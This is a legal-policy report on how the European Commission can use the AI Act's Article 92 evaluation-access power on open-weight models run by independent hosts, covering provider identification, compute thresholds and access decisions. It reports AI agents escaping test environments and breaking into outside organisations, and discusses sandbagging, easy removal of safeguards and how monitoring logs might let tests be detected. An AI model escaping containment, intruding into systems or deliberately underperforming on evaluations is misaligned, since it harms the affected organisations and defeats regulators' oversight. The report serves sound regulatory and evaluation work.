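# Using the EU AI Act's evaluation-access power on open-weight models run by independent hosts

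## The access power and how open-weight models spread

Article 92 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The Commission may demand access to a model from its provider, roughly the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, the provider can simply give the Commission's experts access to test it.

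The access power is harder to use on open-weight models, because the provider publishes the trained parameters as files that anyone may download and run. If the Commission suspects that such a model helps users break into computer networks, it may want to test the model as people in the EU encounter it. The provider can give the Commission access to its own servers, but not to those of a Dutch hosting company or a Spanish bank that downloaded the files, and it may not know that either has a copy.

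The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online text of the Act current to 27 July 2026, places the duty to give access on the provider or its representative and mentions nobody else. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), hereafter the Implementing Regulation. They let the Commission ask for access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model but do not specify whose infrastructure.

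### Models, systems and hosts

A model is a large mathematical function. Training sets the numbers inside it, which engineers call weights or parameters. Inference means running the trained function on an input to get an output. Anyone with the weights, the right software and enough computing hardware can run inference without the developer's help. "Open-weight" means only that the weights are available. The training data and code may remain secret, and the licence may restrict what users do.

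The Act separates AI models from AI systems. Recital 97 treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. A chatbot on a website, for example, is a system built around the language model that produces its answers. The distinction determines which authority is responsible. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while market surveillance authorities, usually national, enforce most of the rules on systems.

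Under the Act, a downstream provider builds a model, whether its own or someone else's, into an AI system of its own. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional activity. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Providers of these models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks.

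Some companies download open weights, load them onto their servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. Engineers would say that such a company has deployed the model, but it may not be a deployer under the Act. A deployer must use an AI system, and a bare model behind an API arguably lacks the further parts that would make it one. Even if it is a system, its users are the customers, who write the inputs and act on the outputs while the company supplies a service.

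Small changes in the business can change the answer. If the company puts a chat website under its own brand in front of the model, it probably becomes the provider of an AI system. If its own staff use the model to answer letters, it is a deployer for that purpose. A regulator could also argue that an API with default instructions and a content filter is already an AI system, and the Act's definition is broad enough to make this a serious argument. If the argument succeeded, the company would be a provider of an AI system but still not a deployer.

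None of the Act's labels fits reliably, so this report uses the neutral term "independent host" for anyone who runs a copy of the weights on infrastructure that the provider does not control and who is not acting for the provider. A host's legal status depends on what else it does.

### Where copies run

| Place | Who controls the machines | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own API | The provider, often on servers it rents | All use of the model there |
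| Rented cloud servers | The cloud company owns them; the customer decides what runs | Nothing, unless the provider is the customer |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company, which offers the model from a catalogue | Whatever its contract with the cloud company allows, if there is one |
| Repository | The repository's operator, which stores files | Download counts |
| Independent inference company | The company, on its own or rented servers | Public offers and prices |
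| Private on-premise machines | A business, public body or individual | Nothing |

Who owns the machines does not reliably indicate who controls the model running on them. A provider may run its official API in a cloud company's data centre, and an inference company may rent servers in the same building. The cloud company owns both sets of machines but may know little about what either customer runs on them.

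Hugging Face, the best-known model repository, stores models and datasets for others to download. People commonly say that repositories "host" models, but a repository that only stores files performs no inference, so it has no running copy to examine. Some repositories also sell inference as a separate service, and for that service they belong in another row of the table. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download can supply a thousand servers and an automated test may fetch the same files every night.

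Inference companies are the easiest independent hosts to find because they advertise. They compete on price and speed, which gives them a reason to compress the weights or change the software around them. Private machines are the hardest to find, particularly when a business runs the model on an internal network. Copies inside other companies' products fall between the two, with the end user seeing a brand name but not the model's name. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports two American cases: Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the rental platform Airbnb used a model from Alibaba for customer service.

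### How far the models have spread

The figures for 2026 are mostly American and measure running copies only indirectly. AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* attributes the figure in its title to *Two Loops* (2026), a March paper for a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. It also cites the paper for a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, meaning altered versions that other people have uploaded. Both figures are second-hand and call for caution. The derivative count includes models that may never run outside their author's computer, and it leaves out unaltered copies, even though one on a busy server may answer millions of requests. A regulator cannot use either figure to estimate how many copies operate in the EU.

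The evidence on traceability is better. The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, with document requests and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Their first finding, in November 2026, was that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. They explain that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, none of which have to disclose where it came from. The committees want Congress to support American alternatives, so they have a motive to stress how widely Chinese models have spread, but less motive to stress the finding that matters here, that they cannot trace the copies. If congressional committees able to demand documents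 could not do so, a provider with only a download counter will do no better.

The same investigation shows why a regulator might want to look beyond the provider's servers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, and anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Testing the model through the provider's API, with the safeguards in place, would not reveal what an altered copy can do.

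### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the Commission says, the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical compliance dialogues with them. The Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

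The AI Office also opened three reporting tools, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. One is for complaints about providers of AI systems under the Office's supervision, one is for whistleblowers who work with providers, and one is for downstream providers with a complaint against the maker of the model they built on. All three are about providers, so someone who notices an independent host serving a dangerous version of a model has no obvious tool for reporting it, unless the host is also a provider.

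The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The monitoring question is awkward for open-weight providers because they can see very little of how their models are used outside their own APIs.

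Some of the recipients may well be open-weight providers. Virkkunen said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which does not name them.

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have drawn most of the attention. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from test environments at both companies and broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response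 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model is placed on the market. That exemption would not help the provider of an open-weight model already on the EU market. However the dispute is resolved for OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluating a published model faces a different obstacle.

By early December the Commission had still "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, according to a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or January. The statement implies that the Commission had not ordered access to either company's models over the incidents. It does not cover what the Commission has done about other providers, including those that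 publish weights.

The publicly reported steps against general-purpose model providers, from August to December, are all requests for information. In November, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations followed. Their open letter, which Uuk describes, suggests that they knew of none under way. This is weak evidence that no access decision exists. Under the EU treaties, such a decision takes effect when the Commission notifies its addressee, without publication, so a provider of an open-weight model could have received one in private. Anyone preparing a decision should assume that there is no public precedent and ask the AI Office whether there is an unpublished one.

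Staff numbers limit how many evaluations the Commission can run. The unit responsible for them had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the Office who works on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain considers the projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed the November letter and campaigns for stricter enforcement, but its concern about staffing is well founded, because 36 people cannot inspect hundreds of hosts one by one, even if the law gives them access.

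### The example model

The later steps use a hypothetical example in which a company established outside the EU releases an open-weight model in 2026. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are established, so the company's location does not exempt it.

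The model has 800 billion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for any one token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Models of this type send each token through only a part of the network, which makes them cheaper to run than their size suggests. The company trained the model on 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

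6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^25

The result is 44 per cent above the threshold of 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The estimate is approximate and covers only the main training run, but the true figure would have to be almost a third lower to fall below the threshold.

Whoever runs the model needs all 800 billion parameters available, including those that are idle for a given token. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, which requires a server with several linked AI chips. A mid-sized company can rent such a server by the hour.

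People in the EU can reach the example model through the provider's own API, two cloud marketplaces and about 400 independent endpoints. An endpoint is a network address to which a customer can send requests. One company may operate several, so there may be fewer companies than endpoints. There are also private copies, but neither the provider nor the AI Office knows how many.

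## Finding the provider who must answer

The Act's rules on AI systems assign duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Its rules on general-purpose models regulate only the provider, as the European Commission notes in its answers to common questions. An access decision must therefore name the model's provider. A company that only stores or serves the files could argue that it has no duty under Article 92, and a court would probably agree.

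Most of the tests for identifying the provider come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a decision that departs from them would need a good explanation.

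### Is the model general-purpose?

The European Commission uses an indicative criterion to identify general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance every task that such a model should be able to perform. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Shortly before the duties began to apply in August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

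The criterion has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it proves broadly capable. The example model generates text and was trained with 144 times the threshold number of operations, so it qualifies unless the provider can show that its abilities are narrow.

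The same compute figure determines whether the Act presumes systemic risk, so the AI Office should check how the provider reached it. The guidelines give the rule of six operations per parameter per token only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Applying it to all 800 billion parameters of the example model would give 1.92 × 10^26 operations, more than thirteen times too many. The guidelines' general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. Idle parameters add almost no operations, so the estimate of 1.44 × 10^25, based on active parameters, is correct.

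Hardware records can be used to check the compute a provider reports. The guidelines' second method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. Suppose the provider reports 8,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and averaging 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, the training run should have taken about 53 days to use the reported compute. If the logs show 100 days, the provider has reported only about half of its compute.

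The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, and an error of that size would still leave the example model just above the systemic-risk threshold. The provider must count the compute used for the main training run, for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including samples it threw away. It may leave out the compute used for evaluations, for failed experiments and for training any larger model whose outputs it used to train its own.

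### Does uploading the weights place the model on the EU market?

A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Under Recital 97, it can do this through software libraries, APIs, direct downloads or physical copies. The European Commission's guidelines also count the first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download on the EU market. A company that publishes weights on Hugging Face for EU users to download has therefore normally placed the model on the market.

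It is not entirely clear whether uploads by individuals and universities meet the requirement of commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid API is acting commercially, but a doctoral student who uploads a model built for a thesis may not be. The European Commission says only that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market", and such cases need individual assessment.

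A model enters the EU market only once, when it is first supplied there. A Dutch company that later loads the same weights and sells access to them is supplying a model that is already on that market.

### Developer, uploader and repository

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the guidelines, if a company develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository, the provider is that company, not the repository's operator. If one company trains a model for another, and the second releases it, the second is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

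These examples resolve most cases in which one body develops the model, another uploads it and a third stores the files. If a research subsidiary trains the example model for its parent company, the parent publishes it under its own brand, and Hugging Face stores it, then the parent is the provider. If the subsidiary trained the model on its own initiative, it is less clear who the provider is, and the European Commission would look at evidence such as the contracts between the two companies to see under whose authority the training took place.

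The provider is harder to identify when weights are leaked. An outsider who uploads them has neither developed the model nor had it developed, and the developer has not chosen to supply it. If the developer has never offered the model in the EU, the model may have no provider under the Act's wording.

The name on a repository account may not be the name of a legal entity, so the AI Office should compare it with the names in the licence, the API's terms of service and the technical report. For a systemic-risk model, the AI Office may already have better evidence in the form of a notification from the provider. Providers must notify the Commission of these models through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that has notified a model as its own will find it hard to deny later that it is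 the provider.

### Developers that exclude the EU

Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model only outside the EU is still the model's provider if a customer builds it into an AI system and sells that system in the EU. If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that brings the system to the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

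The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* that the Commission does not explain how a developer must declare the exclusion. One line in a licence might be enough, or it might fail if anyone in the EU can still download the files. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the developer's conduct matches its licence. The example provider sells API access to customers in the EU, so it cannot rely on the exception.

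Where a developer excludes the EU, the guidelines could make a host a provider even if it trained nothing. The legal basis for this is weak. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a company that builds a finished model into its product does neither, so the Court of Justice could decide that the guidelines go further than the Act allows. The rule also covers only companies that integrate the model into a system, so a host that sells only API access to the model could argue that it isn't covered. Even if the rule holds, the new provider can give the AI Office access to its own servers but probably knows little about how the developer trained the model.

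### When a host or modifier becomes the provider

Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply. The European Commission considers a modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

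For the example model, a third is 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Suppose that a host fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents:

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^21

This is about 1/1,300 of the threshold. With 256 of the chips described above, again running at 40 per cent, the host could finish the job in ten hours. Reaching the threshold on the same hardware would take a year and a half and more than 13 trillion tokens.

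A modifier who does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

| What a company does with the example model | Does it become a provider? |
|---|---|
| Stores the files for others to download | No |
| Serves the unaltered weights through an API | No, because it did not develop the model |
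| Compresses the weights to run them more cheaply | Almost certainly not, because this takes little or no training |
| Uploads the files again under a new name | No, because renaming a model is not developing it |
| Fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens | Not under the indicative test |
| Trains it further on 14 trillion tokens and releases the result in the EU | Yes, of the modified model |
| Trains a separate small model on its answers and releases that in the EU | Probably, if the small model is itself general-purpose |

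Merging two models by averaging their weights takes hardly any new computation. But the guidelines' method for calculating a model's total training compute includes the compute behind all the merged weights. A regulator could argue that the one-third test should likewise count the second model's training, which might make a hobbyist the provider of a systemic-risk model. The guidelines do not address this result, and it fits badly with their aim of leaving minor modifications alone.

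The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The AI Office should therefore expect few or none of the 400 independent endpoints serving the example model to belong to a provider of a general-purpose model. The most likely exception is a company that has built its own product model on open weights, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's. The AI Office would need that company's training figures to check whether its modification meets the criterion.

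Compute is a poor guide to the risk of removing a model's safeguards, which takes little computing but may greatly increase the risk of misuse. Under the guidelines' general principle, a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make the modifier a provider, and the threshold of one third of the original compute is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies a narrower test, under which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed that threshold.

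The AI Office could rely on the general principle against someone who distributes a version without safeguards. That person would have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including notifying the Commission, even if removing the safeguards took only an afternoon. A court might well find this disproportionate, particularly because, according to the FAQ, modifiers below the threshold don't have these duties.

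The original provider is usually the better party to address. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of small, common modifications, including the removal of safeguards. An evaluation of the original model can therefore reasonably test how easily users can remove its safeguards and how the model behaves without them.

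### What the open-source exemptions remove

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some open-source providers from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These providers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, and open weights reveal little about either the policy or the data.

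To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It accepts requirements to credit the author and to share derivatives on similar terms, and proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

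To keep the exemptions, the provider also must not monetise the model. Charging commercial users while letting academics use it for free counts as monetisation, as does offering the model only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site. Collecting users' personal data in return for access usually counts too. Optional paid services do not, so a provider can sell API access as long as the weights remain freely available elsewhere.

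These exemptions do not cover systemic-risk models, so they help the example provider only if it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Act grants them because open release helps research and makes models more transparent, but neither benefit reduces the danger from a very capable model. The European Commission notes in an earlier set of answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that people can more easily circumvent or remove safeguards once a model is open. Providers may therefore need to assess and reduce the risks before release.

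The exemptions remove only listed duties in Articles 53 and 54, so the AI Office can still use its Article 92 power to evaluate models. The provider of a small open-source model remains a provider and can receive an access decision. However, the AI Office could not demand technical documentation that the provider never had to write, the provider might have no representative in the EU, and an evaluation could check compliance with fewer duties.

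### Challenges to the compute thresholds

The think tank CERRE (2025) questions whether compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for risk. France and Germany pushed for a threshold higher than 10^25 to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

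The Commission concedes much of this. In its guidelines, it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but defends it as the most suitable measure at present, mainly because providers can estimate it easily. A spokesperson told Pinsent Masons, a law firm, that many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add measures of capability. Meanwhile, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

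The reply is stronger for models below the threshold than for those just above it, whose providers must take on the full duties unless they can persuade the Commission otherwise. The Act lets the example provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. At only 44 per cent above the threshold, the model may lag well behind the leading models of late 2026, and the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. The provider would have to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and could not rely on the safeguards it had added. Its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument.

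If the Commission accepted the argument, or raised the threshold above 1.44 × 10^25, the open-source exemptions could apply to the example model. The AI Office should therefore check the model's current classification immediately before preparing a decision.

### Representatives and older models

A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies. The example provider therefore needs one. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests for information show it expects non-EU providers to have appointed one. The representative is the AI Office's contact in the EU and can submit documents for the provider, but may have no technical control over the model. If the provider has not appointed a representative, it has breached the Act but is still the provider.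 However, fining a company with no presence in the EU may be difficult.

A provider's obligations can also depend on the model's age. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still reports this deadline after the July 2026 amendments to the Act. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in late 2026 may still have the later deadline if it was developed from a model that was on the market in early 2025. The Commission accepts this consequence and notes that establishing which model a version came from may require unpublished details of its training.

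It is unclear whether the later date also postpones the duty to give access. Article 111(3) gives providers of older models time to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", and a provider could argue that these include the duty under Article 92. The Commission could answer that the delay applies to the standing duties of model providers in Chapter V of the Act, while Article 92 is an investigative power in a different chapter. The provider's reading is closer to the text, but it would prevent the Commission from compelling an evaluation of a dangerous older model for another eight months. To avoid the dispute, the AI Office should ask the example provider when the pre-training run began and whether any model from that run was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

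## Preparing and issuing the access decision

The Commission does not have to open formal proceedings against a provider before it orders access to a model. Article 5(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets it investigate first and decide later whether to pursue a fine. An access decision normally takes five steps:

1. The Commission requests information from the provider under Article 91.
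2. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider under Article 92(7).
3. The AI Office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board), which represents the member states.
4. The AI Office settles the legal ground for the evaluation.
5. The Commission adopts the decision and notifies the provider.

In practice, the AI Office needs a provisional legal ground before the third step, because the Board can hardly comment on an evaluation without knowing its purpose.

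### Information request, dialogue and consultation

Article 91 lets the Commission ask model providers for the documentation they must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

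For an open-weight model, the most useful questions are about what one cannot learn from the published files. The AI Office could ask the example provider how it tested the model's hacking abilities, whether its own API runs the published weights, and which unpublished versions it keeps. The last answer matters for the later access decision because the Commission cannot usefully order access to a version it does not know exists.

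The structured dialogue is optional and covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to make the dialogue compulsory before every access decision (BSA, 2026), but the Commission declined.

Skipping all contact with the provider would still be risky. Recital 164 of the Act extends to model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. These include a right to be heard, as CCIA Europe, another industry association, points out in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). A provider could argue that the Commission must hear it before ordering access. That argument would be much weaker if the AI Office had used the dialogue to explain what access it intended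 to request and to invite comments.

The AI Office must consult the Board, but Article 92 does not specify how and gives the Board no veto. Uuk reports that the Board last met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. If the AI Office wants a decision in January, it would have to consult the Board in writing or arrange an extra meeting. It should not skip the consultation to save time, because EU courts can annul a decision made without a compulsory consultation.

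In the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 92, the requirement to consult the Board applies to the evaluation itself, whether or not the Commission requests access. The AI Office can download the example model's weights without asking anyone, but if it formally evaluates them under Article 92, it arguably still has to consult the Board and have a legal ground.

### Compliance or systemic risk

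Article 92(1) gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. Under point (a), it may assess whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Under point (b), it may investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for models classed as posing systemic risk.

The AI Office can use the compliance ground for any general-purpose model, including a small open-source one. The ground is difficult to apply because the Act does not define "insufficient". A provider that ignores the request or answers half of it has clearly supplied too little. A complete and honest answer may also be insufficient if it leaves the provider's compliance uncertain. Suppose the example provider reports that its model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with hacking, but never tested the model after fine-tuning had removed the refusals. The AI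 Office could reasonably conclude that it cannot determine from documents whether the provider has assessed the risk properly.

The AI Office should send a formal request for information before it issues an access decision. Documents that a provider volunteers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, are probably not "information gathered pursuant to Article 91", so the Office could not rely on the compliance ground just because those documents are inadequate.

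The systemic-risk ground does not require an earlier information request. Article 92 mentions one trigger in particular, a qualified alert from the scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (Springlex, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, 2024). Under Article 90, the alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name the provider's point of contact (ai-act-law.eu).

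At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to the rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The European Commission has recruited 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The panel has been in place only since June 2026, and on 23 November it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and cyber risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office does not have to wait for an alert. The Act's phrase "in particular" makes an alert the leading example of a reason to investigate, so other evidence can also justify an investigation.

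After an alert, Article 90 requires the Commission only to inform the Board before using its powers, but Article 92 requires consultation and makes no exception for alerts. The AI Office should consult the Board with or without an alert.

An access decision for the example model is more likely to survive a challenge if it relies on both grounds and gives separate reasons for each. The systemic-risk ground fails if the provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk, and the compliance ground may fail if the model is old enough to have the later compliance deadline of August 2027.

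### What the decision must contain

Article 92(4) and Article 2(1) of the Implementing Regulation together require the decision to specify:

- its legal basis
- the purpose of the request and the reasons for it
- the technical means, tools and components through which the provider must give access
- the conditions of access
- the deadline
- the fines for failing to provide access.

The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, including for performance, latency and throughput. Latency is the delay before the model answers, and throughput is the amount of text it can process in a given time. Both can determine whether an evaluation is feasible. Suppose that the AI Office wants the example model to attempt 2,000 hacking tasks 50 times each, and that an attempt takes 20,000 tokens:

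2,000 × 50 × 20,000 = 2 × 10^9 tokens

The tests would take about 46 days at 500 tokens per second and less than five days at 5,000. A provider that left its ordinary customer limits in place could comply with a vaguely worded decision and still delay the evaluation for weeks.

Even without a stated minimum, Article 2(2) forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This probably covers low rate limits and automatic systems that suspend an account when its user keeps asking how to break into networks. Naming the known obstacles in the decision is still better than arguing afterwards about whether they were material.

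### The forms of access

Article 2(2) lists the forms of access that the Commission may request. The list is open, and the Regulation defines none of its items.

An API gives evaluators only what a customer gets, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. "Internal access" most naturally means access to the tools and model versions a provider reserves for its staff, such as a version from before safety training.

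Source code may include the programs that trained the model, the software that runs it and the filters used with it. Evaluators who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and examine the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Access to the hosting infrastructure would show the settings under which a copy runs, although the Regulation does not specify whose infrastructure this covers.

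The Commission may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". System state presumably means what a running system holds besides the weights, such as hidden instructions, the conversation so far and permissions to use other software. An evaluator might find a hidden instruction to refuse hacking requests, delete it and repeat a request the model had refused. If the model now helps, the safeguard depended on an instruction that any independent host can leave out.

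BSA objected that modifying the state could mean changing a live model, and asked that the power be limited to inspection. The final text keeps the power to modify. An access decision can address this objection by requiring a separate copy of the model that serves no customers, which would also prevent other users from interfering with the tests.

The Commission may request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it. If employee access were the limit, a provider could reduce the Commission's access by restricting its own staff.

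### How much access is justified?

BSA and CCIA Europe criticised the draft Implementing Regulation for going too far. CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method and deeper access to be a last resort. It relied on Article 78(2) of the Act, which allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. BSA wanted the Commission to delete source code, weights and employee-level access from the list.

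Article 92(3) expressly includes source code in the access the Commission can request, and the Commission could not have removed that power by leaving it out of an implementing regulation. BSA's argument that the code adds nothing of value to an evaluation and could reach competitors is therefore a weak case against access.

The case against handing over secret weights is much stronger. They are valuable trade secrets and a target for foreign states, and regulators otherwise expect providers to guard them closely. Putting a copy on the Commission's machines would create another place from which they could be stolen. BSA also noted that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance, lets them give outside evaluators other kinds of access, such as an API or a secure hardware environment.

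The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, defended deep access in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). It argued that tests through an API can miss systemic risks, and cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Evaluators with the weights have more ways to check for sandbagging. For instance, they can train the model briefly on a task and see whether an ability suddenly appears.

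Uuk also asked for access to versions without safety measures, because testing the released version may hide what the model can do. The final text does not mention these versions, but it requires the provider to give access to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation, so a decision can cover these versions.

The security objection to sharing weights largely does not apply to open-weight models. Anyone can already copy the example model's files, so the Commission's copy adds no risk of theft. Security objections still apply to whatever the provider has kept secret, including unpublished versions and source code.

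The two sides also disagreed about logging. Article 2(3) lets the Commission have logging disabled if the logs could track its access, but only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supported this because a provider that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe answered that Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep them secure, and that they need logs to do so. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose.

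Both concerns are legitimate, and a decision can largely meet both. It could let the provider record when the evaluators connect and how much computing they use, but forbid it to record their questions and the model's answers. BSA itself has suggested a similar approach, an agreed logging protocol.

The AI Office is still working out how employee-like access should operate. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work with a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop's questions include how long such access should last and how to resolve disputes about its scope. If the AI Office issued an access decision before the workshop, it would have to settle these questions in the decision.

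### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026) quotes much of the draft's wording, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises other parts.

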